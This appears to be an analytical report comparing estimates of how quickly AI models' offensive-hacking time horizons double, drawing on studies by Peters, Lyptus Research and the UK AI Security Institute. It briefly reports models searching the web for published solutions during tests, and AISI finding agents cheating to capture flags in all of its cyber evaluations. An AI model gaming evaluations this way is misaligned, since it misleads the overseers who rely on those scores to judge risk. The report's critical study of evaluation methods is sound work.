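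If γ is not 1, the error depends on the length of the task. At γ = 0.8, a task that really takes ten times as long as another has a recorded time only 6.3 times as long. A model whose true 50% horizon is h₅₀ then has a recorded horizon of c · h₅₀^γ, and taking logarithms gives

log₂(recorded horizon) = log₂ c + γ · log₂ h₅₀

If the true horizon doubles b times a month, the recorded one doubles γb times a month, so the measured doubling time is the true doubling time divided by γ. If the measured doubling time is 4.7 months, the true one is 3.8 months when γ is 0.8 and 5.6 months when γ is 1.2.

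Researchers can't detect this kind of error from the models' results. Replacing t with r in the logistic formula changes the slope from β to β/γ, but the new curve fits the successes and failures exactly as well as the old one. To find γ, researchers need accurate human times for both short and long tasks.

Leaving out failed attempts probably pushes γ below 1, because it shortens the recorded times of long tasks the most. That would make progress look slower than it is. Experts who overestimate long tasks, or competition clocks that run overnight, would push γ above 1 and make progress look faster than it is. AISI's suite combines timings with estimates, and it isn't clear whether the combined error pushes γ above or below 1.

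Real errors may not follow this formula. If Lyptus's times are right and the tasks are comparable, Peters's times were too short by a factor of about 27 at the short end of InterCode-CTF and 1.1 at the long end of NYU CTF, but too long by a factor of four at the long end of *Cybench*. No single pair of values for c and γ produces all three errors. The doubling time then depends on how large the error was at the task lengths where older and newer models' horizons fell.

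One check on the estimated times is to drop them and refit the trend. *Think Fast* (2026) does this for models answering questions without writing out their reasoning first, and finds that the doubling time changes little when only questions with measured human solve times are kept. This is mildly reassuring about estimates, but those were mostly short-answer questions rather than hacking tasks that take hours. AISI's post doesn't report the same check for its suite, and with so few baselines for the longest tasks, the check would be of little use for judging the newest models.

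### The Last Ones: 20 hours or 14?

Estimates for a long attack can be very uncertain. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", its simulated corporate network, but a summary of AISI's March 2026 paper on its ranges gives about 14 hours.

It's unclear why the figures differ. AISI may have revised its estimate, or the two figures may refer to different versions of the range. Small changes in judgement would be enough to explain the gap, since 20 hours averages 37.5 minutes per step and 14 hours averages about 26. An estimator could plausibly be off by about 11 minutes on each step, and the errors would cancel only if some were too high and others too low.

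The gap is about half a doubling, so on a trend that doubles every 4.7 months, it would move the date at which models reach the range's length by about two and a half months. It doesn't affect AISI's published doubling times, which exclude the ranges.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty for AI?

AISI accepts that the tasks that take people a long time aren't always the ones that are hard for AI models, and this more basic objection would remain even if the timings were perfect. Peters suggests that hacking might be harder for models than programming work of the same length, because it often requires long exploration with little useful feedback, and because a single wrong step can ruin an attack without showing what went wrong. A programmer usually has more chances to find and fix a mistake.

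*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, a LessWrong post, argues that a property of tasks used for forecasting should be measurable and interpretable, have a stable trend over time, and be sufficient to explain why some tasks are harder than others. Human time probably isn't sufficient, and it is becoming hard to measure as tasks get longer. The post recommends tracking several properties together, especially the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to complete a task.

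AISI replies that human baselines give "a more objective measure of task difficulty than alternative metrics". This is persuasive when the alternative is a competition's own label of "easy" or "hard". It is also a good reason not to infer human times from models' performance, as *BRIDGE* does, if those times are then used to measure the models. But the argument properly applies only to tasks that somebody has timed. Most of AISI's tasks have only an expert's guess, and a guess that a task would take 12 hours is closer to a difficulty label than to a measurement.

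The objectivity of human time also doesn't resolve the complaint that it leaves too much unexplained. If newer suites contain more long tasks that happen to be easy for models, horizons will rise even if the models haven't improved. The proposed cost measure also has a drawback for tracking trends, because the cost of completing a task with AI falls as models improve, while the time an unaided expert needs doesn't depend on the model.

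## What did the first independent studies find?

Peters reported in July 2025 that the best models' 50% horizon for hacking tasks was about six minutes and was doubling about every five months. Lyptus Research, which he went on to found, published a larger study in April 2026. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, and a 50% horizon of just over three hours for the best models. The two doubling times cover different periods, so their similarity does not mean that the second study confirmed the first. Lyptus also changed the test so much that the six-minute and three-hour horizons are not points on one trend.

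### Nine models and a six-minute horizon

Peters tested nine models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue a piece of text, so he gave them zeros on all 190 CTF challenges without testing them, which seems fair. The other models worked on these challenges as agents on an isolated test machine, with up to 15 tool calls (commands or other actions) for each beginners' challenge and 25 for each harder one. Peters did test GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the 362 terminal tasks, with worked examples in the prompt to show what an answer should look like.

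The six-minute horizon for hacking was about a tenth of the 50% horizon that METR had found for software work. The doubling times were much closer, at five months for hacking and seven for software. Peters suspects that the same factors, such as larger models and better training, drive both trends.

The exponential trend has an R² of 0.94, meaning that the line accounts for 94% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. But the line is fitted to only seven models, none of which came out between March 2022 and June 2024. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and the early Claude and Gemini models, but their developers had withdrawn them. This leaves three old models with very short horizons and four recent ones with much longer horizons. A straight line will fit two clusters like these well almost regardless of what happened in between, so the five-month figure mostly reflects how far apart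 the clusters are.

The position of the older cluster is also doubtful. A trend line that reaches six minutes in mid-2025 and doubles every five months would be at about 0.03 seconds in November 2019, the release date Peters uses for GPT-2. The shortest task in his set takes a person half a second, so the bottom of the line is below the range of the tasks and its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If GPT-2's horizon had been one second, the horizon would have had to double about every eight months to reach six minutes.

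### What else could have moved the result

Peters names several weaknesses besides the AI-assisted human times. He considers it nearly certain that the models had seen many of the tasks in training, since all but his own 200 exercises came from public collections. He cites research in which such contamination raised scores by up to about 14 percentage points on some tests and made no difference on others. Here it probably made the trend steeper, because a 2025 model could have been trained on many solutions to competitions held after 2019, which GPT-2 can't have seen.

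The limit on tool calls probably had the opposite effect. The fastest human team needed 25 hours to solve the hardest *Cybench* challenge, and the models had only 25 actions. Weak models would have failed anyway, so a tight limit lowers the strongest models' scores most and hides some of their progress. Peters says only that his prompts and limits could have pushed scores in either direction. With more money, he would have given the models larger budgets.

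With one attempt per task, luck could also change the order of the models. When the small o4-mini came out slightly ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Peters checked the logs, found no obvious errors and concluded that it had probably been lucky on a few tasks. He suggested checking the order with repeated runs on a larger set of tasks that take people at least an hour. Another possible explanation is that Peters used o4-mini to grade the terminal tasks, about two thirds of the set, so it graded its own answers. He lists mistakes by the AI grader as a source of noise but doesn't discuss o4-mini grading itself.

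Getting the tests to work took most of the project. Some tasks in the existing collections were impossible to solve. Peters also repeatedly caught models searching the web for published solutions, until he restricted their network access.

### The plan for a second study

By November 2025 the leading models had improved. In the update announcing their new study, Peters and Payne noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of *Cybench* on the first attempt. On CVE-Bench, a collection of real flaws in web applications, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80%, double GPT-5's score in August.

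Besides professional time estimates and repeated attempts, Peters and Payne wanted a wider range of tasks, because every long task in the first study was a CTF challenge, which they considered a narrow part of offensive work. They proposed adding CVE-Bench and CyberGym so that the long tasks would include real vulnerabilities in real software. They also planned to test more models and check the prompts, logs and grading more carefully. As a stretch goal, they hoped to try more elaborate agents, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to see how much a better scaffold would lengthen the horizon.

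Their main argument for the measure was that outsiders can understand it. A policymaker who hears that models can "sustain a 6-minute offensive task half the time" knows roughly what that means and can ask when to expect hour-long or day-long attacks. They didn't expect a trend line to establish how dangerous the models are, and thought tests like *CyberGym* would be needed for the detail.

### Seven benchmarks

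Payne was the first author of the study that came out of this plan. He built the test software and managed the work with the ten security professionals. *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, a spring 2026 funding appeal by Lyptus Research, puts the group's total grants at $73,000. Some of that money paid for Peters's career change and a second project that the group shelved, and the group still overspent.

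Lyptus kept all five of Peters's benchmarks (standard collections of test tasks) and added the two that he and Payne had proposed, but the total number of tasks fell from 552 to 291. The human times below come from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Human time in Lyptus's set | Tasks in Peters's 2025 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Short terminal commands, some only to be completed or picked from a list | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes | 200 |
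| NL2Bash | Plain English to translate into terminal commands | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes | 162 |
| InterCode-CTF | Challenges from a platform for school students and other beginners | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes | 100 |
| NYU CTF | Challenges from a university competition | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours | 50 |
| *Cybench* | Challenges from professional-level competitions | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours | 40 |
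| CVE-Bench | Known flaws in real web applications to exploit | 2.4 to 4.6 hours | none |
| *CyberGym* | Known memory errors in real software to trigger | 2.8 to 6.5 hours | none |

Rearranging the ranges by length shows which benchmarks supply the evidence for which horizons.

| Human time | Benchmarks with tasks of this length |
|---|---|
| Under 4.5 minutes | CyBashBench, NL2Bash |
| 4.5 to 18 minutes | NL2Bash, InterCode-CTF, CyBashBench (up to 5.6 minutes) |
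| 18 to 35 minutes | InterCode-CTF |
| 35 to 41 minutes | InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF, *Cybench* |
| 41 minutes to 2.4 hours | NYU CTF, *Cybench* |
| 2.4 to 4.6 hours | NYU CTF, *Cybench*, CVE-Bench, *CyberGym* (from 2.8 hours) |
| 4.6 to 6.8 hours | NYU CTF, *Cybench* (up to 6.3 hours), *CyberGym* (up to 6.5 hours) |

The ranges may leave out a few unusually short or long tasks. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, a software engineer's account of a conference in Sydney in July 2026, describes Lyptus's data as reliable up to 12 hours. Either the set contains tasks longer than 6.8 hours, or Lyptus considers its curves reliable somewhat beyond the longest task.

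The best models of early 2026 have estimated horizons of about three hours. Four benchmarks include tasks of about that length, and two of them are made from real vulnerabilities, so these estimates depend much less on CTF challenges than Peters's did. The same isn't true for weaker models, because every task between 18 minutes and 2.4 hours is a CTF challenge, and the tasks below 4.5 minutes are all terminal commands.

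### Three hours, and two doubling times

Lyptus tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, the last two both released in February 2026. With a budget of 2 million tokens per task, the 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across all leading models since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024.

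Peters's five-month doubling time covers 2019 to mid-2025, so the comparable figure from Lyptus is 9.8 months, or growth about half as fast. The similarity between Peters's 5 months and Lyptus's 5.7 looks like a coincidence. Much of the difference between 5 and 9.8 months probably comes from the oldest models. Lyptus's chart, as The Decoder describes it, starts with GPT-2 at 30 seconds, about a thousand times higher than Peters's trend line would put it. Lyptus's human times for terminal commands are longer than Peters's, but only by a factor of about 2 to 11 at the ends of the ranges, so they can explain only part of that thousandfold gap.

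Lyptus's trend since 2024 also implies a longer horizon for the best models of mid-2025, around an hour rather than six minutes. Most of the apparent increase from six minutes to three hours in under a year therefore comes from the new human times, tasks and budgets.

It is harder to tell whether progress sped up around 2024. If horizons doubled every 5.7 months from the start of 2024 and reached about three hours in February 2026, they started at nine minutes or less. Horizons would then have doubled about four times in the four or five years after GPT-2, whose horizon was 30 seconds, so each doubling took at least a year. But the 30 seconds comes from the part of the set with only terminal commands, which may be easier for a model than attacks that take a person the same amount of time. If GPT-2's horizon on real hacking work had been three seconds, the doubling time before 2024 would have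 been seven or eight months, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

The trend since 2024 doesn't have this problem, but it covers only about two years and a little over four doublings. Clark notes that GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 both lie above both trend lines. Growth may still have been speeding up, or the two models may have suited these tasks. Their results can't show which, because both models came out in the same month.

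### How precise are the figures?

Neither The Decoder nor *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives confidence intervals or 80% horizons for the models Lyptus tested. If the intervals are as wide as METR's, which come from a task suite of about the same size, they run from about an hour and a half to more than six hours, and the difference between 3.1 and 3.2 hours is well within that uncertainty. If the curves have the same slope as METR's early software curves, the 80% horizons would be about 40 minutes.

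Joel Becker, a METR researcher who recommended both grants, assessed the work in a comment on the funding appeal. He called the time estimates reasonable, which he said was less common than people might think, and judged that the work compared favourably with AISI's. His assessment is not independent, because he helped fund the study and it uses METR's method. But he also thought that the most recent models would probably complete all of Lyptus's tasks, which is a serious weakness in a test meant to track progress.

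Lyptus itself stresses the token budget as a limitation. Rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with 10 million tokens gave a much longer horizon, and *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the published results as lower bounds on what the models of early 2026 could do. That description applies to bounded tasks with a checkable result. Peters wrote in the same discussion that people can overstate the models' absolute abilities, because attacking an organization with even moderately good defenders is very different from solving an isolated benchmark task.

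### How far behind are open-weight models?

Lyptus also tested GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it trailed the leading closed models by 5.7 months. This is also the doubling time since 2024. If Lyptus measured the lag along that trend line, GLM-5's horizon at release was half the trend's value for the best closed models.

A lag of under six months matters because a company can monitor and block people who use a model on its servers, but not people who have downloaded one. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* concludes that the hacking ability of the leading models may spread in open-weight form fairly quickly. One model is weak evidence for a general lag, but AISI got a similar result for a newer model using a different method, which was to find the closed model that performed most similarly. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well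 on AISI's narrow cyber suite as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

### GPT-5.5 and the end of the scale

*Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum* reports Lyptus's newest figures, which are for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With 2 million tokens per task, the model solved 80.7% of the tasks and had a 50% horizon of 5.1 hours. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the horizon would have grown from 3.2 hours to a little over four in that time. The new result is above that trend, but well within the usual error for a single horizon.

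Lyptus then retried the failures with up to 50 million tokens. The share of tasks solved rose to 92.4%, and the fitted horizon exceeded 12 hours, the limit of the reliable data. If the set still had 291 tasks, only about 22 remained unsolved. Part of the gain came from giving each failed task a second attempt. A model with an even chance of solving a task will solve it 75% of the time in two tries, even with no extra tokens. Still, scores rose with the budget throughout the range Lyptus tested, and its researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

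Peters had expected this. He wrote in the spring that the pace of progress had surprised him and that models with higher budgets would "certainly" reach the dataset's ceiling. Becker urged Lyptus Research to write much harder hacking tasks, though he later became less sure that the group should concentrate on hacking. Peters replied that writing such tasks takes more security expertise than the group has. He preferred to have AI agents and professional human attackers target the same real, consenting organizations and compare the results. Two professionals cost about $30,000 a week, so the $73,000 in grants would have paid for about two and a half weeks of their work.

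## What has the UK AI Security Institute found?

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, though much of the drop is probably because the two estimates cover different periods. In May, it reported that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

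### The narrow cyber suite

The narrow cyber suite behind these estimates covers vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, and had 96 tasks by July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models and sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen need a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten.

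These levels play no part in the horizon. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

AISI averages ten runs per task for models up to Claude Opus 4 and five for models from GPT-5 onwards. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the standard error of its measured success rate is 16 percentage points with ten runs and 22 with five. The newer half of the trend is therefore a little noisier.

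AISI caps all these runs at 2.5 million tokens. AISI and Irregular, a security company, had already concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that horizons measured on low token budgets are too conservative. The horizon estimates also use a simple scaffold. AISI once raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points by spending two weeks improving the scaffold. A weak scaffold could distort the trend if it holds newer models back more than older ones.

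Cheating could push the estimates the other way. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets the flag by cheating looks successful unless somebody reviews the run. AISI didn't state in its post on doubling times whether it had removed such runs.

### The 8-month estimate

AISI first published the 8-month doubling time on 18 December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report gave only the 50% horizon, which rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. These endpoints are vague. Growth from exactly ten minutes to exactly an hour over 30 months would mean a doubling time of almost a year. Doubling every 8 months requires about 13-fold growth over the same period, for example from 6 minutes to 80.

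AISI called the figure "an estimated upper bound", which means the true doubling time could be shorter and progress faster. It didn't explain why, but an appendix suggests one reason. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version and plotted the result at the original release date. This makes those models look better than they were at release and flattens the trend.

The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, applied the figure to "some cyber tasks" and said the report was not a prediction. AISI added in May 2026 that its November estimate had also been 8 months at 80% reliability.

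### Why did the estimate fall to 4.7 months?

AISI kept its February estimate internal until May. The estimate uses the 80% horizon and starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step before answering.

The likely explanations for the fall are the new models, the later starting date and perhaps the human times. The December report relied on expert estimates of those times, but by May AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks. The switch to 80% can't explain the fall, because the November figure was the same at both levels. A change of token budget probably can't either, since AISI gave old and new models the same 2.5 million tokens.

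AISI doesn't say how much each change contributed, but rough arithmetic gives the extremes. Suppose the November fit covered 30 months, the last 10 of them after reasoning models appeared. At one doubling every 8 months, the horizon doubled 3.75 times in all. If it was already doubling every 4.7 months during the last 10 months, 2.1 of those doublings happened then, which leaves 1.6 for the first 20 months, or about one a year. In this case the pace changed once, in late 2024, and the February estimate is lower only because it leaves out the slower period before that.

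At the other extreme, the new models account for the entire drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. In that case, the horizon kept doubling every 8 months until about August 2025, then grew faster with the models of the following six months. To average 4.7 months per doubling over the 16 months to February 2026, it would have had to double every 2.8 months in the last six.

The first account is probably closer to the truth. When Lyptus Research used a later starting date for its trend, with the same tasks and human times, its doubling time fell 42%, from 9.8 to 5.7 months. AISI's fell 41%. The Lyptus result shows that a later start can produce a fall of this size without any new models, though the close match is limited evidence because Lyptus's longer series goes back to 2019 and depends heavily on a doubtful horizon for GPT-2. AISI describes its February figure as an acceleration from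 its November one. If the starting date explains most of the difference, the acceleration happened around late 2024, not over the winter of 2025.

### Leaving out one model at a time

When AISI recalculated the 4.7-month doubling time leaving out each model in turn, it got between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model.

Horizons grow 7.6-fold in a year if they double every 4.1 months, 5.3-fold if they double every 5.0 months, and only 2.8-fold if they double every 8 months. Even the slowest refitted trend is therefore much faster than the November estimate, so no single model can explain the difference. Removing one model cut the doubling time by 0.6 months, which means that model had been flattening the trend. It was either an early model with an unusually long horizon or a late model with an unusually short horizon.

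Removing one model at a time and refitting the trend can't reveal an error that several models share. If the six longest tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest, the horizons of all the strongest models are too long, and removing one model doesn't correct the others. The check would also miss two lucky results from the same month, because either one would keep the trend line too high when the other was removed. Every refit uses the same tasks, human times, token cap and starting date, so the check can't show how much those choices matter.

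For these reasons, the range from 4.1 to 5.0 months shouldn't be read as a margin of error. AISI publishes no margin of error for the doubling time, although it could calculate one by refitting the trend to each of the 1,000 resamples it already draws for the models' horizons. It also reports no leave-one-out check for the 8-month figure, which is based on even fewer models.

### Two models above both trends

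AISI left Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 out of the 4.7-month estimate and plotted them against it, on a chart with a line for each of the two earlier estimates. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes older models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the bottom left and the two newest rising sharply above both lines. If both lines started from the same point in October 2024, the faster one would be three times as high as the slower one by April 2026, when the two models came out.

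AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Both results come from the same month, so they can show a jump but not how fast horizons will grow afterwards. The size of the jump is also uncertain because both models completed nearly all of the suite's longest tasks.

Some of the jump may also come from how AISI dates its results. For the May post, it had access to a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better on cyber tests than the version it had tested before release. If AISI plotted the newer version's score at the model's original release date, the jump looks steeper than it was. The same practice made AISI's earlier trend look flatter, because in that data the newer versions were of the oldest models.

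### The latest estimate

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, estimates the frontier 80% horizon as roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 2-hour figure is surprisingly low, given that Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt under the same cap. It may be low partly because AISI used a penalized fit for this post. METR found that a penalty on steep slopes had generally lowered its own 80% horizons. AISI may also have taken the figure from its trend line instead of from the best model's own horizon.

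As of 4 December 2026, AISI appears to have published no later estimate of a cyber time horizon. Its newest cyber result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), came out on 1 December. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test*, AISI said that cyber capabilities had advanced faster in 2026 than its own forecasts, which it had kept raising throughout the year.

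### How far behind are open-weight models?

A horizon chart can also show how many months one group of models trails another. To find an open-weight model's lag, start at its point on the chart and move left at the same height until you reach the closed models' trend line. The horizontal distance is the lag. If D is the doubling time of the closed models' trend,

lag = D · log₂(h_closed / h_open)

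where h_open is the open-weight model's horizon and h_closed is the height of the trend line on the day that model came out. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, an open-weight model with a 30-minute horizon lags by 4.7 months if the closed trend has reached an hour, and by 9.4 months if it has reached two hours.

In its December report, AISI used a version of this method that needs no trend line. It took each leading closed model on METR's horizon chart, found the first open model to match or exceed it, and counted the months between their releases. The lag was at most eight months across METR's tasks, most of which aren't about hacking. The method leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet, so it can miss the longest lags.

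A hacking study that AISI published in July 2026 compares success rates instead of horizons. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from a set of 96. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The same models matched when AISI used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

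AISI's overall figure for the lag is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month upper end comes from GLM-5.2's results on the cyber ranges. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then. V4-Pro's lag on the ranges must therefore be more than seven months, so the 4-to-7-month figure describes the best open-weight model.

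Lags found by matching models are also coarse, because they depend on when companies release closed models. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If GLM-5.2 had been slightly weaker, it could have matched Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, and its lag would have been seven months instead of four.

The same lag means a larger gap in ability when the leading models improve faster, so a shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller gap. If closed models' horizons double every 4.7 months, the current lag of 4 to 7 months makes them 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those of open-weight models. In 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI's February estimate implies that closed models' horizons were already doubling every 4.7 months then, which would put the earlier ratio at 2.4 to 4.4 and mean that open-weight models have been catching up. If they were doubling every 8 months instead,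 the earlier ratio was only 1.7 to 2.4, and the gap hasn't narrowed.

They are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

AISI warns that it can't predict from the study whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump. Until an open-weight model matches the April models, the lag behind them grows by a month every month. The next candidate was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July, with plans to publish its weights by the 27th. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*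 (2026) that it trailed the leading closed US models.

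## Why do the published doubling times differ?

The published doubling times range from 4.7 to 9.8 months. A horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year, so small differences in D compound quickly. Over two years, the slowest estimate gives about 5-fold growth and the fastest about 34-fold.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Models released | Reliability | Tasks | Budget per attempt |
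|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, all models | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold | 2019 to February 2026 | 50% | 291, from seven benchmarks | 2 million tokens |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2023 to 2025 | 50% and 80% | Narrow cyber suite | 2.5 million tokens |
| Lyptus Research, recent models | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | 2024 to February 2026 | 50% | The same 291 | 2 million tokens |
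| Peters, July 2025 | 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2019 to June 2025 | 50% | 552, from five benchmarks | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF challenges |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | Narrow cyber suite | 2.5 million tokens |

None of these estimates includes a model released after February 2026. In December AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but it gave no new doubling time.

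Isolating a cause requires changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. Lyptus did this with the starting year, and AISI did it with the reliability level and with single models. The five estimates provide no such comparison for tasks, token budgets or scaffolds. The best evidence on those factors is how much they change one model's horizon, which is weaker evidence about the trend.

### Starting year

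Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cut Lyptus's doubling time by 4.1 months, the largest effect anyone has isolated. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of general AI capability. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted those three measures best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A trend that starts before late 2024 averages the two speeds, so it looks slower the further back it goes. Epoch AI adds that several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the change may have been more gradual.

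The starting year could also explain why Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months is longer than AISI's 4.7. The first 2024 model in Clark's list of those Lyptus tested is Claude 3 Opus, released in March. From then to February 2026 is 23 months, or 4.0 doublings at Lyptus's rate. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months for the last 16 of those months, as AISI estimates, that accounts for 3.4 doublings and leaves 0.6 for the first seven months. That is about one doubling a year, roughly the pace AISI's November estimate implied for the period before reasoning models. So the two studies may agree about the months they share, though the match could be luck, since they used different tasks and reliability levels.

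Clark's list has no models from 2023. Horizons could have started growing faster at any time after GPT-3.5 in 2022, and Lyptus's data couldn't show it.

### Choice of models and reliability level

Leaving out any one model changed AISI's February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is far too little to explain the range in the table. The choice of models may matter more for trends that run past February. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines cyber test results into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The seven-month figure is for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026, which was much stronger than an earlier internal version.

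The reliability level seems to matter even less. AISI's November estimate was the same at 50% and 80%. AISI didn't publish a 50% figure for February, so this may no longer hold for the newest models.

### Tasks and human times

The gap between Peters's 5 months and Lyptus's 9.8 is harder to explain, though much of it probably comes from the oldest models' horizons. Lyptus's eight extra months of data should have shortened its doubling time, because horizons were growing quickly in those months. The difference must come from the tasks, the human times, the budgets or the choice of models in between. Lyptus changed all of these at once, and the published results aren't enough to separate their effects.

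The mix of tasks can also affect a trend on its own. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* tested GPT-5.3 Codex on multi-stage scenarios separately from single-skill tasks in network attacks, vulnerability research and evading detection. If a model is much better at one of these than another, its horizon in a combined suite depends on how many tasks of each kind the suite has at each length. Lyptus's trend since 2019, for example, compares the oldest models' work on terminal commands with the newest models' work on real vulnerabilities and hard CTF challenges.

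### GPT-5.3 Codex with 10 million tokens

Lyptus reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. On Lyptus's trend since 2024, an increase of that size would take ten months.

This overstates the effect of the budget, because the model also got a second attempt at every task it had failed. Even with the same budget, a second independent attempt would raise a 50% chance of success to 75%. Lyptus's later retries of GPT-5.5 have the same problem. A fair comparison would also rerun the tasks the model had solved, since some of those successes were lucky and would fail the second time.

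The formula used to calculate horizons can also be used to estimate how large this effect could be. With two independent attempts, a model needs only a 29% chance of success on each to have a 50% chance overall. If its success curve has a slope of 0.6, like METR's early software curves, its chance per attempt falls to 29% on tasks 2.8 times as long as its single-attempt horizon. A second attempt alone would then raise GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 8.6 hours, most of the way to 10.5 hours. With a slope of 1.0, it would raise the horizon to 5.7 hours.

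Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. The tasks near GPT-5's horizon split into thirds that it always, sometimes and never solved. If the tasks near GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon split the same way, and it solves the middle third half the time, a second attempt would raise its success rate from 50% to only 58%. That would lengthen its horizon to about 4.6 hours, so most of the increase to 10.5 hours would come from the extra tokens.

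Lyptus could have controlled for this by also rerunning the failures with the original limit of 2 million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which describes the rerun, doesn't mention such a control, and neither does The Decoder. Another check needs no new runs. If a second attempt succeeded with fewer than 2 million tokens, the higher limit probably wasn't the reason. Lyptus has published its data, so anyone could count these cases if the logs record token use.

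AISI and Irregular avoided the problem in their study of token budgets. They gave each attempt a large limit from the start (50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular) and recorded when it succeeded, so they could calculate the success rate at any smaller budget from the same attempts. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and that the models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the first 10 million tokens.

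AISI's later horizons also suggest that much of Lyptus's gain was real. AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon was seven times as long with 20 times the tokens. At that rate, five times the tokens would lengthen GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to about 8.8 hours. This is only a rough check, because the models, tasks and reliability levels differ.

### Should the token budget stay fixed?

AISI keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens so that horizons stay comparable and measurable, although this understates what the models can do. Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to a higher cap. At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost AISI about $10 and none cost more than $60. Five runs on each of its 96 tasks would therefore cost about $4,800 per model, which a government institute can afford. Money is a bigger problem for Lyptus Research. The two-month budget in its funding appeal included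 $5,000 for running models, while a more ambitious plan asked for $150,000, partly to test them with adequate token budgets.

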